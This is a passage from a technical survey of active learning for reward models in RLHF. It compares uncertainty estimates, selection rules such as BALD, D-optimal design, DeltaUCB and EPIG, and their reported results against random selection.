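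Heads that share a backbone and a dataset can easily converge on the same answer, so several projects add a penalty that keeps each head close to its own random starting weights. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that checks individual steps in mathematical solutions. The model's performance kept improving with more heads, up to about 32.

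Epistemic neural networks get the same effect from a single network, which takes a randomly drawn extra input z, called the epistemic index. Giving the network the same item with different values of z produces different predictions, and their spread serves the same purpose as disagreement between ensemble members. In Osband and colleagues' version, the output is the sum of three parts: an ordinary prediction, a small trainable network, and a small "prior" network with random weights that training never changes. At first, the prior network makes predictions vary with z everywhere. Training then adjusts the trainable part until the sum fits the labels for every z, which cancels the variation near the training data. Far from the data, the labels don't constrain the sum, so predictions still vary with z. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, this design was better at jointly predicting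 several labels than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to reward models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They put an epistemic network on top of a frozen language model and, in one of their selection rules, chose the pair whose preference probability varied most across draws of z. The same group at Google DeepMind later used an ensemble of heads on a nine-billion-parameter model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They report a more than tenfold reduction in the labels needed from simulated raters, but their method also updated the policy continuously, so the reduction doesn't measure how good the uncertainty estimates were.

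Other methods use one model and measure how far a new pair lies from the training data. For instance, a Bayesian linear head treats the final layer's weights as uncertain and assigns more uncertainty to responses whose internal features differ from those in the labelled comparisons.

### Gleave and Irving's negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found no benefit from using ensemble variance with language models. Christiano and colleagues had earlier used it successfully on most of their robot and Atari tasks.

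They used human comparisons of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,858 comparisons in the pool and 50,719 for testing. Their reward model had 417 million parameters. Each selection rule chose 4,096 comparisons, one at a time, by drawing 16 at random from the pool and taking the one that scored highest. They compared random selection with three active rules:

- uncertainty sampling, which takes the pair with a predicted probability closest to 0.5
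- variance, which takes the pair on which the ensemble's predicted probabilities differ most
- Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and takes the item to which that member gives the highest reward.

None of the three did significantly better than random selection. The same was true at 1,024 comparisons, and when the models were tested on summaries of news articles.

Gleave and Irving suspected that uncertainty sampling failed because label noise varied so much between pairs of summaries that it masked the epistemic uncertainty. But selecting by variance, which is supposed to exclude label noise, failed too. Either the estimates were poor, the selection rule used them badly, or the comparisons in the pool were all about equally informative.

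To test whether an ensemble's variance tracks its error, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. This "oracle" supplied the labels for a new ensemble, so they knew exactly how much label noise each pair had. They measured the ensemble's error on each pair as the divergence between its prediction and the oracle's, then checked whether pairs with higher variance had larger errors. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36, with 42 members. They estimated that the ensemble's estimated uncertainty explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble therefore estimated epistemic uncertainty poorly, but it estimated total uncertainty well. Its average probabilities were well calibrated, so among pairs given a 70% chance, the predicted choice was right about 70% of the time.

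Gleave and Irving attribute this to all the members starting from the same pretrained language model. Only the final layer began with different random weights, and fine-tuning on a small dataset doesn't change the other layers much. They saw a trade-off, because staying close to the pretrained model lets a reward model learn from few labels but also makes the members too alike for their disagreement to be a good measure of uncertainty. The robot and Atari reward models didn't have this problem because they were trained from scratch.

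An improvement would also have been hard to detect in this experiment. Even with all 92,858 comparisons, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with raters on only about 62% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Any differences between the selection rules had to appear within that narrow range, over five training runs each. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that summarisation is a narrow task on which random selection may be unusually strong. The result is good evidence against a large gain in this setting, but much weaker evidence against a modest one.

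### What later work has found

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used the same Reddit data with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen seven-billion-parameter model. BALD again did no better than random selection, even with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. It did help on the news articles, which differed from the training data.

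Their explanation is more about choosing many comparisons at once than about the uncertainty estimates. As *BatchBALD* (2019) explains, BALD was meant to choose one item and retrain immediately. Taking the few hundred highest-scoring items together adds up their scores as if each label would teach the model something different. In Melo and colleagues' experiment, only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct. When they added a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen, their rule matched random selection with 33% fewer labels. Removing either this term or the uncertainty score showed that both mattered, so the uncertainty estimates were probably useful. Repetition is a less convincing explanation of the 2022 result, because Gleave and Irving's rules picked each comparison from a new random set of 16, which made them less likely to choose many near-copies.

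*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: small heads, larger add-on modules called adapters, random dropout of parts of the network, and a Bayesian linear head. It counted a prediction as confident when the intervals for the two responses' rewards didn't overlap, and ranked methods by how often their confident predictions were right and how often they were wrong. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more. Methods that kept the starting model frozen did much better when it had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs. If shared pretraining were the main problem, this extra training should have made them worse. Part of the gain may be better accuracy, which the ranking also rewards, but the result suggests that good internal features can matter more than having very different ensemble members.

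*RewardUQ* also found diminishing returns from larger models and attributed them to overconfidence. Melikidze and colleagues, whose selection methods depend on uncertainty estimates, still want better ones.

Two studies from 2025 measured more directly whether uncertainty predicts mistakes. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a single model that judges a pair of responses together and estimates its uncertainty from how far the pair lies from its training data. On two benchmarks, the model ranked fewer pairs correctly as its estimated uncertainty rose. The trend was highly statistically significant, but with thousands of pairs even a weak trend would be. In a more practical test, sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger AI judge raised accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs, so the estimates were at least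 good enough to find errors that the stronger judge could fix.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models from different random seeds on labels from a third, "gold" model, which stood in for true quality. On ordinary responses, disagreement between the two had almost no correlation with gold score (−0.05). On responses generated to provoke disagreement, the correlation was −0.70. The reward model gave both sets of responses similar scores, so it had mostly overrated the worse responses in the second set. Disagreement therefore looks more useful for detecting unusual responses than for ranking ordinary ones. This may be why BALD helped Melo and colleagues on unfamiliar news articles but not on Reddit posts.

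Total uncertainty can still be useful where labels have little noise. Duan and colleagues got better results by selecting solutions that showed either a probability near 0.5 or disagreement between heads than by using one of these signals alone. A step in a mathematical proof is right or wrong, so a prediction near 0.5 usually means that the model has something to learn.

### Four hard cases

If two responses differ only by a comma and every ensemble member gives them almost the same score, each member predicts a probability of about 0.5 that the first is preferred. The entropy is then about 1 bit and the mutual information is close to 0. Uncertainty sampling would choose this pair first, whereas BALD would correctly choose it last.

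But this works only if disagreement is measured on the difference between the two responses' scores. Suppose three members score the first response 2, 5 and 8, and each gives the second response the same score as the first. The scores vary widely, but all three members predict the same preference probability. *RewardUQ* bounds that probability by comparing the top of one response's interval with the bottom of the other's. With intervals one standard deviation either side of the mean, the bounds here would be 0.002 and 0.998, so a worthless comparison would look extremely uncertain. Xu and colleagues make a related objection to measuring uncertainty on single scores. Comparisons fix only the differences between rewards, so members can score all of a prompt's responses higher or lower without disagreeing about any preference.

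Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar quality, either. If the two responses differ by one digit in a drug dose, every member may score them alike, and mutual information will then be just as low. One part of the RM-Bench benchmark tests whether reward models can detect small changes in content when the style favors the worse response. Xu and colleagues report that a leading model got 46.6% of these pairs right, slightly worse than guessing.

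Raters may be firmly and evenly split on a contested value question, such as whether an answer about assisted dying should stress personal choice or the protection of vulnerable people. BALD may at first select pairs of answers that differ in this way, while the ensemble members still disagree about which answer most people prefer. This is reasonable, because the labels don't yet show that people are split. With enough labels on similar questions, the members should all predict a probability near 0.5, and mutual information should fall.

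The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish this split from a tie in which raters have no preference, since the difference in reward is zero in both cases. *RewardUQ* describes an alternative, used in some other work, that gives each response's reward its own random spread. A wide spread pulls the predicted preference towards 0.5 even when the average rewards are far apart. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes measuring disagreement directly by having several people judge the same item. This takes many labels, because even with ten raters, a pair on which the population is evenly split produces a result of 7–3 or more lopsided about a third of the time.

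Label noise also depends on what the model can see. If older and younger raters reliably give opposite answers, their disagreement is noise to a reward model that sees only the text, but a model that also knew the rater's age could learn to predict it. (What such splits do to the fitted reward is a separate matter.)

A confusing prompt causes the opposite problem. If the prompt is a garbled fragment of text unlike anything the ensemble has seen, half the members may confidently prefer one response and half the other. Mutual information is then high, so BALD sends the pair to a rater, who can only guess. The formula relies on one of the members being roughly right about what the rater will say, and here none is. Enough labels on garbled prompts might teach all the members to predict 0.5, but a prompt can be garbled in endless ways. Melo and colleagues list a version of this problem as a limitation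 of their own rule, since a term that rewards unusual prompts can also reward nonsense. Filtering out unintelligible prompts seems a better remedy than refining the measure of uncertainty.

The most serious case is a wrong score with nothing to indicate that it is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. One response is concise and useful and scores 8. Another is long, full of bold type and buzzwords, and scores 20. A common training method compares each response's score with the average for its group, here 9, so the good response gets a slightly negative training signal and the bad one gets a strongly positive signal.

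An ensemble helps if its members make different mistakes. If one member scores the long response at 20 and the others at 5, their disagreement shows that the score is unreliable. But if every member learned from its training data that bold type goes with quality, all ten may give the response a 90% chance of winning when only 20% of raters would choose it. This is the last row of the table, where variance and mutual information are both zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement reveals only the part of the error that differs between judges, while the part they share moves the average score that optimisation exploits. Using uncertainty to protect against bad rewards therefore requires assuming that the reward can't be very wrong where the uncertainty is low. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* states this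 assumption explicitly.

Comparisons are somewhat safer than single scores in this respect. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied groups of AI models that simulate people's answers to questions. Disagreement between the models predicted errors in the differences between estimates considerably better than errors in the estimates themselves, probably because an error shared by both estimates cancels out. Likewise, if a reward model overrates both responses to a prompt by the same amount, its comparison of them is unaffected. But if it overrates bold type and only one response uses it, the error doesn't cancel. *Wrong Together* also estimated a bias for each question using seven calibration countries, and subtracting it reduced the average error in other countries from 0.194 to 0.129. The equivalent for a reward model is to collect human labels on a random sample of pairs, including those on which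 every member of the ensemble agrees.

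## Rules for choosing which responses to compare

Given the same predictions and uncertainties, one selection rule sends raters two responses that the reward model scores almost equally, while another sends them the pair with the largest predicted difference in score. Each rule also produces a selected set with a higher proportion of some kinds of comparison than the pool has.

### What a rule can choose

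A comparison needs a prompt, two responses and a rater, and developers can choose any of these or leave them to chance. Melikidze and colleagues tested rules for choosing the two responses only. Melo and colleagues choose the prompt and responses together, from ready-made comparisons. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) first select the prompts on which the language model has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability over many possible responses. They then generate two responses to each prompt and apply another rule to the pairs. They calculate entropy from the summed log-probabilities of all the word pieces in a response, so their prompt selection probably over-represents prompts that need long answers.

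The two responses can answer different prompts. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics* that the Bradley–Terry formula also works for such pairs. These comparisons can show how the rewards for one prompt relate to those for another, which same-prompt comparisons can't. But they can be strange to judge, as when a rater has to compare a poem with tax advice.

Choosing raters requires a model of how they differ. Liu and colleagues describe a common one, which multiplies the difference in reward by a reliability number c for each rater:

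P(rater prefers A to B) = σ( c · ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) )

Under this model, the information in one label is proportional to c² · p(1 − p), where p is the probability above. If A is better by 1, this quantity is about 0.42 for a careful rater with c = 2 and about 0.06 for a careless rater with c = 0.5. If A is better by 4, the careless rater's label is more informative, because the careful rater's answer is almost certain in advance. The best rater therefore depends on the pair. Liu and colleagues describe a method that chooses the rater and the pair together, and note that many other methods assume a rater is equally reliable on every subject.

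The language model can also label some pairs itself. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers to each reasoning problem and pairs the most common answer with the least common one. When most samples agree, COACT usually keeps the model's own label. It sends pairs with low agreement to an outside labeller, along with some high-agreement pairs from problems unlike those the model is known to have solved.

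### Near ties

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair with the smallest predicted gap in reward. Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, instead prefer pairs for which the size of the training update has a high mean relative to its standard deviation. The size varies because the update depends on which response the rater chooses. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the two possible updates have sizes proportional to 1 − p and p, where p is the predicted probability that the rater chooses the first response. If both choices are treated as equally likely, the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 1 / |2p − 1|, so this rule also favors near ties.

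Neither rule considers how precisely the model knows the gap. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a greedy rule that does. It picks the pair with the highest value of

w − |ĝ|

where ĝ is the predicted gap and w is the half-width of its confidence interval. The score is positive only if the interval includes zero, which means that the model hasn't yet established which response is better. A pair with a predicted gap of 2 and a half-width of 1.5 scores −0.5, because the size of the gap is uncertain but the winner isn't. A pair with a gap of 0.3 and a half-width of 0.5 scores 0.2, so raters see it first.

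Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee. Its goal is to rank both responses correctly in every pair in the pool, with a chosen probability such as 95%. The difficulty of a pool is

ρ* = min over λ of max over pairs of V(λ) / g²

Here λ is the share of labels each pair receives, g is a pair's true gap, and V(λ) is the variance of the estimated gap, per label, under that plan. The best plan prioritizes pairs whose estimated gap is most uncertain relative to the true gap. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of labels the algorithm needs is proportional to ρ*, plus terms that don't grow as the gaps shrink. Zhao and Jun prove a matching lower bound for any method with the same guarantee. If no true gap exceeds 3, the ρ* term is within a factor of about 2.8 of that bound.

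The greedy rule saves labels on the easy pairs. Suppose 100 pairs share no features, and the true gap is 0.1 in one pair and 1 in the other 99. A rule that reduces uncertainty evenly gives every pair as many labels as the hard one needs, so its total is proportional to 100 / 0.1² = 10,000. The greedy rule's total is proportional to 100 + 1 / 0.1² = 200.

The guarantee assumes that the reward model can match the true preferences exactly and that no pair is an exact tie. The confidence interval is valid only if earlier answers didn't influence which pairs people labelled, but in active learning they do. The algorithm therefore ends by collecting new labels for all the chosen comparisons and fitting the final model to the new labels alone, which roughly doubles the cost of labelling.

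All these rules over-represent pairs of similar quality, such as two good answers that differ in tone or two answers with the same mistake. They also select pairs on which raters are evenly split.

### Fisher information and D-optimal design

The final layer of a reward model usually computes the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the response. Fisher information measures how tightly a label constrains those weights. With a single feature that differs by d between the two responses, the information is

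p(1 − p) · d²

The informativeness of a pair is the product of p(1 − p) and d². The factor p(1 − p) is small when the answer is nearly certain in advance. Shen and colleagues compare such pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. The factor d² is large when a small change in the weights would change the prediction a lot. A lopsided pair with p = 0.9 and d = 3 gives 0.09 × 9 = 0.81, while a tie (p = 0.5) with d = 1 gives 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so the lopsided pair is more than three times as informative.

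With many features, d becomes a list of differences and the information becomes a matrix, the sum of p(1 − p) · d dᵀ over the chosen pairs. D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, chooses the batch that gives this matrix the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. It also avoids choosing pairs that give the same information. Suppose there are two features and the batch contains two pairs, each with p = 0.5. The determinant is 0.5 × 0 = 0 if both pairs differ by 1 in the same feature only, but 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 if each differs by 1 in a separate feature.

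The "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier labels before calculating the determinant. For one new label, this means choosing the pair with the largest p(1 − p) · V, where V is the current variance of the predicted gap. Because finding the best batch would require checking an enormous number of combinations, Shen and colleagues calculate how strongly the determinant depends on each candidate when all are included, and choose the candidates with the most influence.

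Some related rules use only the features and ignore the predicted probability. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradients of the policy's own DPO reward as features and picks the pair whose difference in gradients is least like those of the pairs already chosen. Long responses tend to have smaller gradients, so *ActiveDPO* rescales all gradients to the same magnitude to avoid favouring short responses.

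These rules over-represent pairs that differ in many ways, perhaps in style, length and content. They are likely to miss a pair of answers that differ only by one digit in a drug dose, because the features hardly differ. The current reward model also supplies p, so if it is wrongly 99% sure of a ranking, the rule multiplies d² by only 0.0099 and will probably skip the pair. Liu and colleagues add that these methods often rely on a local approximation to a nonlinear reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good the approximation is.

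### Rules that look for the best response

A dueling bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won. The usual aim is to find the best option without choosing too many poor ones along the way. Melikidze and colleagues adapted three rules from this field, using an ensemble to give each response a lower and an upper bound on its reward:

- Double Thompson sampling draws a random reward for every response from between its bounds and takes the response with the highest draw. It then redraws until a different response comes top, and compares the two. After a fixed number of attempts it picks the other response at random.
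- MaxMinLCB finds the response with the best worst case, meaning the one whose lowest plausible chance of winning, against its most dangerous rival, is highest. It compares that response with that rival.
- InfoMax picks the pair whose preference probability has the widest interval between its bounds, whatever the quality of the responses.

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB disproportionately select pairs of strong responses. This makes sense in a live product, where users receive the selected responses. But a paid rater loses nothing by reading a bad response, and a reward model trained on few bad responses may not learn to identify them.

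InfoMax is closer to the uncertainty rules in the previous section. Like them, it combines separate intervals for the two responses, so it can waste labels on pairs of nearly identical responses.

### Large predicted gaps

Muldrew and colleagues choose the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward, the opposite of uncertainty sampling. Melikidze and colleagues propose two versions of this rule that also account for uncertainty. Double reverse Thompson sampling draws random rewards for all the responses and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, the upper bound on one response's reward minus the lower bound on the other's.

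Both versions build on the "delta learning hypothesis", which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to earlier work. It holds that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. An extreme application uses no raters. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better.

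These rules over-represent pairs of one strong and one weak response. DeltaUCB and double reverse Thompson sampling also select responses with very uncertain scores, because a wide interval makes an extreme score more plausible.

### Variety and a stated target

BAL-PM, the rule with which Melo and colleagues avoided repetitive prompts, adds a term for the prompt to the mutual information of the pair:

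mutual information + b · ( log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / m )

D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to one of its nearest neighbours in the language model's m-dimensional feature space, so it is large where prompts are sparse. n(x) is the number of already chosen prompts near x, and b sets the weight of the whole term. The digamma function, ψ, grows roughly like a logarithm. The rule updates n(x) after each pick without waiting for a label, so it can spread out a batch of thousands of prompts. The mutual information stays the same until the next round of training.

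BAL-PM over-represents unusual prompts, which can be neglected users' requests as well as the nonsense mentioned earlier.

Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) instead asks developers to say where the model has to be right. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, developed it for classification in general. They objected that BALD values all information about a model's parameters, including information that affects only obscure inputs. In their experiment, BALD led to worse classifiers as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more obscure inputs to choose from. EPIG is defined as

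EPIG(q) = average over targets q* of I( label on q ; label on q* )

For a reward model, q is a candidate comparison, q* is a comparison drawn from the target distribution, and I is the mutual information between their labels. The rule picks the candidate whose label would give the most information about the labels on the target comparisons.

In the earlier example, half of an ensemble's members gave a pair a probability of 0.1 and half gave it 0.9. As a candidate, that pair scores 0.53 bits under BALD, whatever the target. If the same members split in the same way on a target pair, EPIG is 0.32 bits, because a label on the candidate would also indicate which members' predictions to trust on the target. If all the members agree on the target pair, EPIG is zero.

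The target comparisons don't need labels, so developers could use private conversations as the target while showing raters only prompts from a public pool. EPIG over-represents whatever the target contains, so its value depends on how well developers guess which responses the policy will write after training.

### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a prompt has four responses with these predicted rewards and standard deviations:

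- A: 3.0 ± 0.5
- B: 2.5 ± 0.5
- C: 2.4 ± 0.1
- D: 0.5 ± 1.5

For simplicity, we assume that the four errors are independent and that all bounds lie one standard deviation from the mean. The table shows three of the scores for each pair.

| Pair | Predicted gap | Near-tie score, w − \|ĝ\| | Past-aware D-optimal, p(1 − p) · V | Optimistic gap (DeltaUCB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.118 | 1.5 |
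| A–C | 0.6 | −0.09 | 0.059 | 1.2 |
| A–D | 2.5 | −0.92 | 0.175 | 4.5 |
| B–C | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.065 | 0.7 |
| B–D | 2.0 | −0.42 | 0.262 | 4.0 |
| C–D | 1.9 | −0.40 | 0.256 | 3.5 |

Both near-tie rules, the smallest gap and the greedy score, choose B–C. D-optimal design chooses B–D because the model has little information about D and the outcome of B–D is less certain than that of A–D. InfoMax also chooses B–D.

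Double Thompson sampling chooses A and B. A has the highest draw about seven times in eight and B has it the rest of the time, while C and D can never have it. The rule therefore keeps drawing until it has both A and B, unless it runs out of attempts. MaxMinLCB picks the same pair. It starts with A, then chooses B because A's worst case is a 38% chance of beating B.

DeltaUCB and Muldrew and colleagues' rule choose the pair A–D. Double reverse Thompson sampling chooses A–D about seven times in eight and B–D otherwise. D is always the weakest response, because its upper bound is no higher than any other response's lower bound.

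BAL-PM's prompt term is the same for all six pairs, so the choice among them depends only on mutual information. BAL-PM selects B–D, which has the most, at about 0.18 bits. If other prompts were available, the prompt term could lead BAL-PM to skip this prompt.

EPIG can rank pairs only after developers specify which responses the reward model will need to judge. If the trained policy will mostly write responses like A and B, labeling the A–B pair is most useful. A pair that includes D becomes more useful if the reward model also has to judge many responses like D.

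### Why ties and large gaps can both be defended

The arguments for comparing near ties and for comparing responses with a large gap in reward rest on different assumptions about noisy labels. If the true gap is 3, a single label is right 95% of the time. If it is 0.2, a single label is right only 55% of the time, and a majority vote would need about 270 labels to be right 95% of the time. Melikidze and colleagues therefore argue that larger gaps give a less noisy training signal.

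But a predictable answer gives little information about the size of the gap. Estimating a gap near zero with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 100 labels on that pair, while a gap of 3 takes about 550. Near ties therefore need the fewest labels to measure the gap but the most to find out which response is better. Real reward models share information between pairs, which lowers all these label counts but doesn't remove the trade-off.

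Muldrew and colleagues favor pairs with large gaps in predicted reward because these expose confident mistakes. If the reward model gives one response a 95% chance of being preferred, the update is proportional to 0.95 when the rater disagrees and 0.05 when the rater agrees. For a predicted tie, it is proportional to 0.5 either way. By this measure, the confident prediction produces a larger update on average only if it is wrong more than half the time. That may be true of particular kinds of response early in training, but it seems unlikely for a whole pool. The argument is stronger if the two responses also have very different features, because that makes the update larger.

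The case for a large-gap rule is also stronger if the aim is to find a few serious errors. In the previous section's example, a reward model gave 20 points to a long answer full of buzzwords and 8 to a better, concise one. With a gap of 12, the model's predicted probability that the long answer wins is close to 1, so a near-tie rule would never select this pair. A large-gap rule probably would, and even one label could show that something was wrong.

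The two sides also want the labels for different purposes. Zhao and Jun aim to rank every pair correctly, so an error on a reward gap of 0.1 counts as much as an error on a gap of 3. A policy that picks the worse response loses 0.1 points of reward in the first case and 3 in the second. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the final policy.

Choosing pairs with large gaps makes more sense when the labels train a policy directly through DPO, which makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. This gains almost nothing when the two responses are equally good, but moving probability from a bad response to a good one is clearly useful. Obvious pairs are also not redundant at the start of training, when the policy is identical to the reference policy. DPO's implicit reward gap is then zero for every pair, and the model has yet to learn even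 the easy comparisons. In the pipeline of Melikidze and colleagues, an ensemble chooses the pairs but a different model trains on them, so that model may still learn from a comparison that is easy for the ensemble.

The case for comparing near ties is stronger when the reward model is for a policy that is already good. Most of that policy's responses to a prompt will be similar in quality, and a reward model trained mainly on pairs of good and terrible responses may be unable to rank them. It could therefore make sense to start with pairs that differ widely in quality and move towards near ties as the policy improves, while still checking some of the pairs on which the reward model is most confident.

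## Whether active selection beats random selection

Experiments with language models have given conflicting results. In some, a selection rule reduced the number of labels needed by a third or more, while in others active selection saved no labels and several well-known rules did clearly worse than random selection. The choice of rule seems to matter at least as much as whether selection is active or random.

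### Replaying human labels

The cheapest experiment uses comparisons that people have already labelled. The experimenters hide the labels, use a selection rule to pick comparisons, and reveal only the labels for those. This provides real human judgements without hiring raters, but the rule can only select from pairs that people compared for an earlier project.

Early results were mixed. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues found that selecting by ensemble disagreement helped on some of their robot and Atari tasks and hurt on others. Gleave and Irving replayed human labels on Reddit summaries and found no benefit.

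Melo and colleagues used the same Reddit comparisons in 2024 and found that BAL-PM, their rule that favours unusual prompts, clearly beat random selection. The pool held most of 92,858 comparisons, which covered only about 14,000 distinct posts. They ran each method five times and measured log-likelihood, the average log-probability that the model gave to the raters' actual choices on test comparisons. BAL-PM reached the same log-likelihood as random selection with about 33% fewer labels. On 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, a kind of text that was not in the pool, it needed about 68% fewer. The saving on Reddit posts hardly changed when they used language models 10 or 20 times larger.

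Part of this gain may come from a random baseline that would be easy to improve. Each post appeared in six or seven comparisons on average, so random selection often repeated posts, while BAL-PM picked batches with no repeated posts during almost the whole run. A random rule that avoided repeats would need no extra labels and might have narrowed the gap. Melo and colleagues also used 33,083 labelled comparisons to decide when to stop training each model. Both rules had this advantage, but a real project would have to pay for those labels, and the 33% figure doesn't include them.

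### Choosing between 30 models' responses

Melikidze and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of selection rules in 2026. Models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters produced 30 responses to each prompt, and each rule picked two of them for a single comparison. An AI judge scored the responses from 1 to 5 and preferred the higher-scoring one in each pair. The team trained a new reward model on each rule's comparisons and tested it on the benchmark RewardBench 2, which covers six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety.

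The table shows gains on RewardBench 2 over the base model, which scored 0.290. The four prompt sets range in size from about 60,000 prompts (UltraFeedback) to 272,000 (Tulu 3), and the combined set joins the first two.

| Rule | UltraFeedback | Skywork | Combined | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.223 | +0.269 | +0.360 |
| InfoMax | +0.297 | +0.244 | +0.300 | +0.306 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.224 | +0.219 | +0.247 | +0.243 |
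| MaxMinLCB | +0.230 | +0.184 | +0.219 | +0.264 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.312 | +0.256 | +0.309 | +0.348 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.262 | +0.292 | +0.383 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of at least 0.02 as real. By that standard, DeltaUCB, which searches for large gaps in quality, beat random selection on all four sets. InfoMax, which selects purely by uncertainty, beat random selection on two sets, fell just short of the threshold on UltraFeedback, and did clearly worse than random selection on Tulu 3. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, which search for the best response, did not beat random selection on any set.

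The judge's scores may explain this. On the UltraFeedback prompts, double Thompson sampling chose pairs in which the better response averaged 4.86 and the worse one 4.58, so a reward model trained on those pairs gets few examples of bad responses. For DeltaUCB, the averages were 4.71 and 2.11. For InfoMax, which mostly chose responses from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict, they were 3.67 and 3.16.

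The size of DeltaUCB's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. When the team repeated the selection and training on UltraFeedback with five random seeds, DeltaUCB's average gain was 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random selection. The standard deviation was only 0.011, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 0.339 in the table. A more likely explanation is that the reruns used different settings. For each active rule, the team tried 12 combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on RewardBench 2 itself, while random selection has no such settings to tune. DeltaUCB's lead on all four sets is still evidence of a real advantage, but the 0.061 lead on UltraFeedback is probably an overestimate.

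It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from modelling uncertainty. As a further baseline, the team had the judge score all 30 responses and then paired the best with the worst. Without using uncertainty estimates, this method achieved gains of between 0.318 and 0.344 on the four sets, roughly as good as DeltaUCB's. It needs 30 judgements per prompt, so it isn't a practical way to save labels, but it suggests that DeltaUCB works mainly because it finds large gaps with few judgements. DeltaUCB also benefited from building its ensemble on a reward model already trained on other preference data. A project without such a model might choose worse pairs.

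A large gap in quality between responses isn't enough by itself, though. Automatically preferring a 32-billion-parameter model's response to a 0.6-billion-parameter model's gave a gain of only 0.100 on the UltraFeedback prompts. Melikidze and colleagues blame the small gain on a lack of diversity. With only two models in the data, a reward model can presumably do well in training just by learning to recognise which model wrote each response.

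### Results for trained policies

Melikidze and colleagues' main claim is that selected data can match or beat earlier methods with one-sixth of the labels. That claim applies to policies, which they trained directly on the comparisons with DPO. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either of the two large-gap rules did better than policies trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match training on the full set without active selection, a reduction of about a third.

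The next table shows the average gain over the base model on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general conversation. All the results use the UltraFeedback prompts. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that train on the same comparisons with different loss functions.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
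| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

With DPO, both large-gap rules gained more than twice as much as random selection. With IPO and SimPO, random selection nearly matched them. DeltaUCB's lead fell to 0.003 with IPO and 0.009 with SimPO, less than the standard deviations between repeated runs (0.011 and 0.015). Random selection needed the large dataset to achieve this, while the large-gap rules approached their best results with many fewer comparisons. Still, much of their apparent advantage on the full dataset seems to be specific to DPO.

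The InfoMax results show why a selected set should not be judged by only one use. On these prompts, the comparisons InfoMax selected trained a slightly better reward model than random comparisons did, but much worse policies. With IPO, the policy's score on the mathematics benchmark fell from 0.758 to almost zero.

### Selecting while the policy changes

Google DeepMind has published two experiments with simulated raters. In both, the rater was a reward model built on a larger language model and trained on real human preferences. It converted its scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and sampled each choice from that probability.

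Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) kept the policy fixed in their experiment. Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a rule chose two for labelling, in batches of 32 prompts. The researchers tested the reward model by using it to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, then measuring how often simulated raters preferred that pick to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer labels than random selection. It also beat the rule that picks the pair with the most variable preference probability, and the best rule they found that used no uncertainty estimates. This is good evidence that uncertainty estimates can help, at least with simulated raters.

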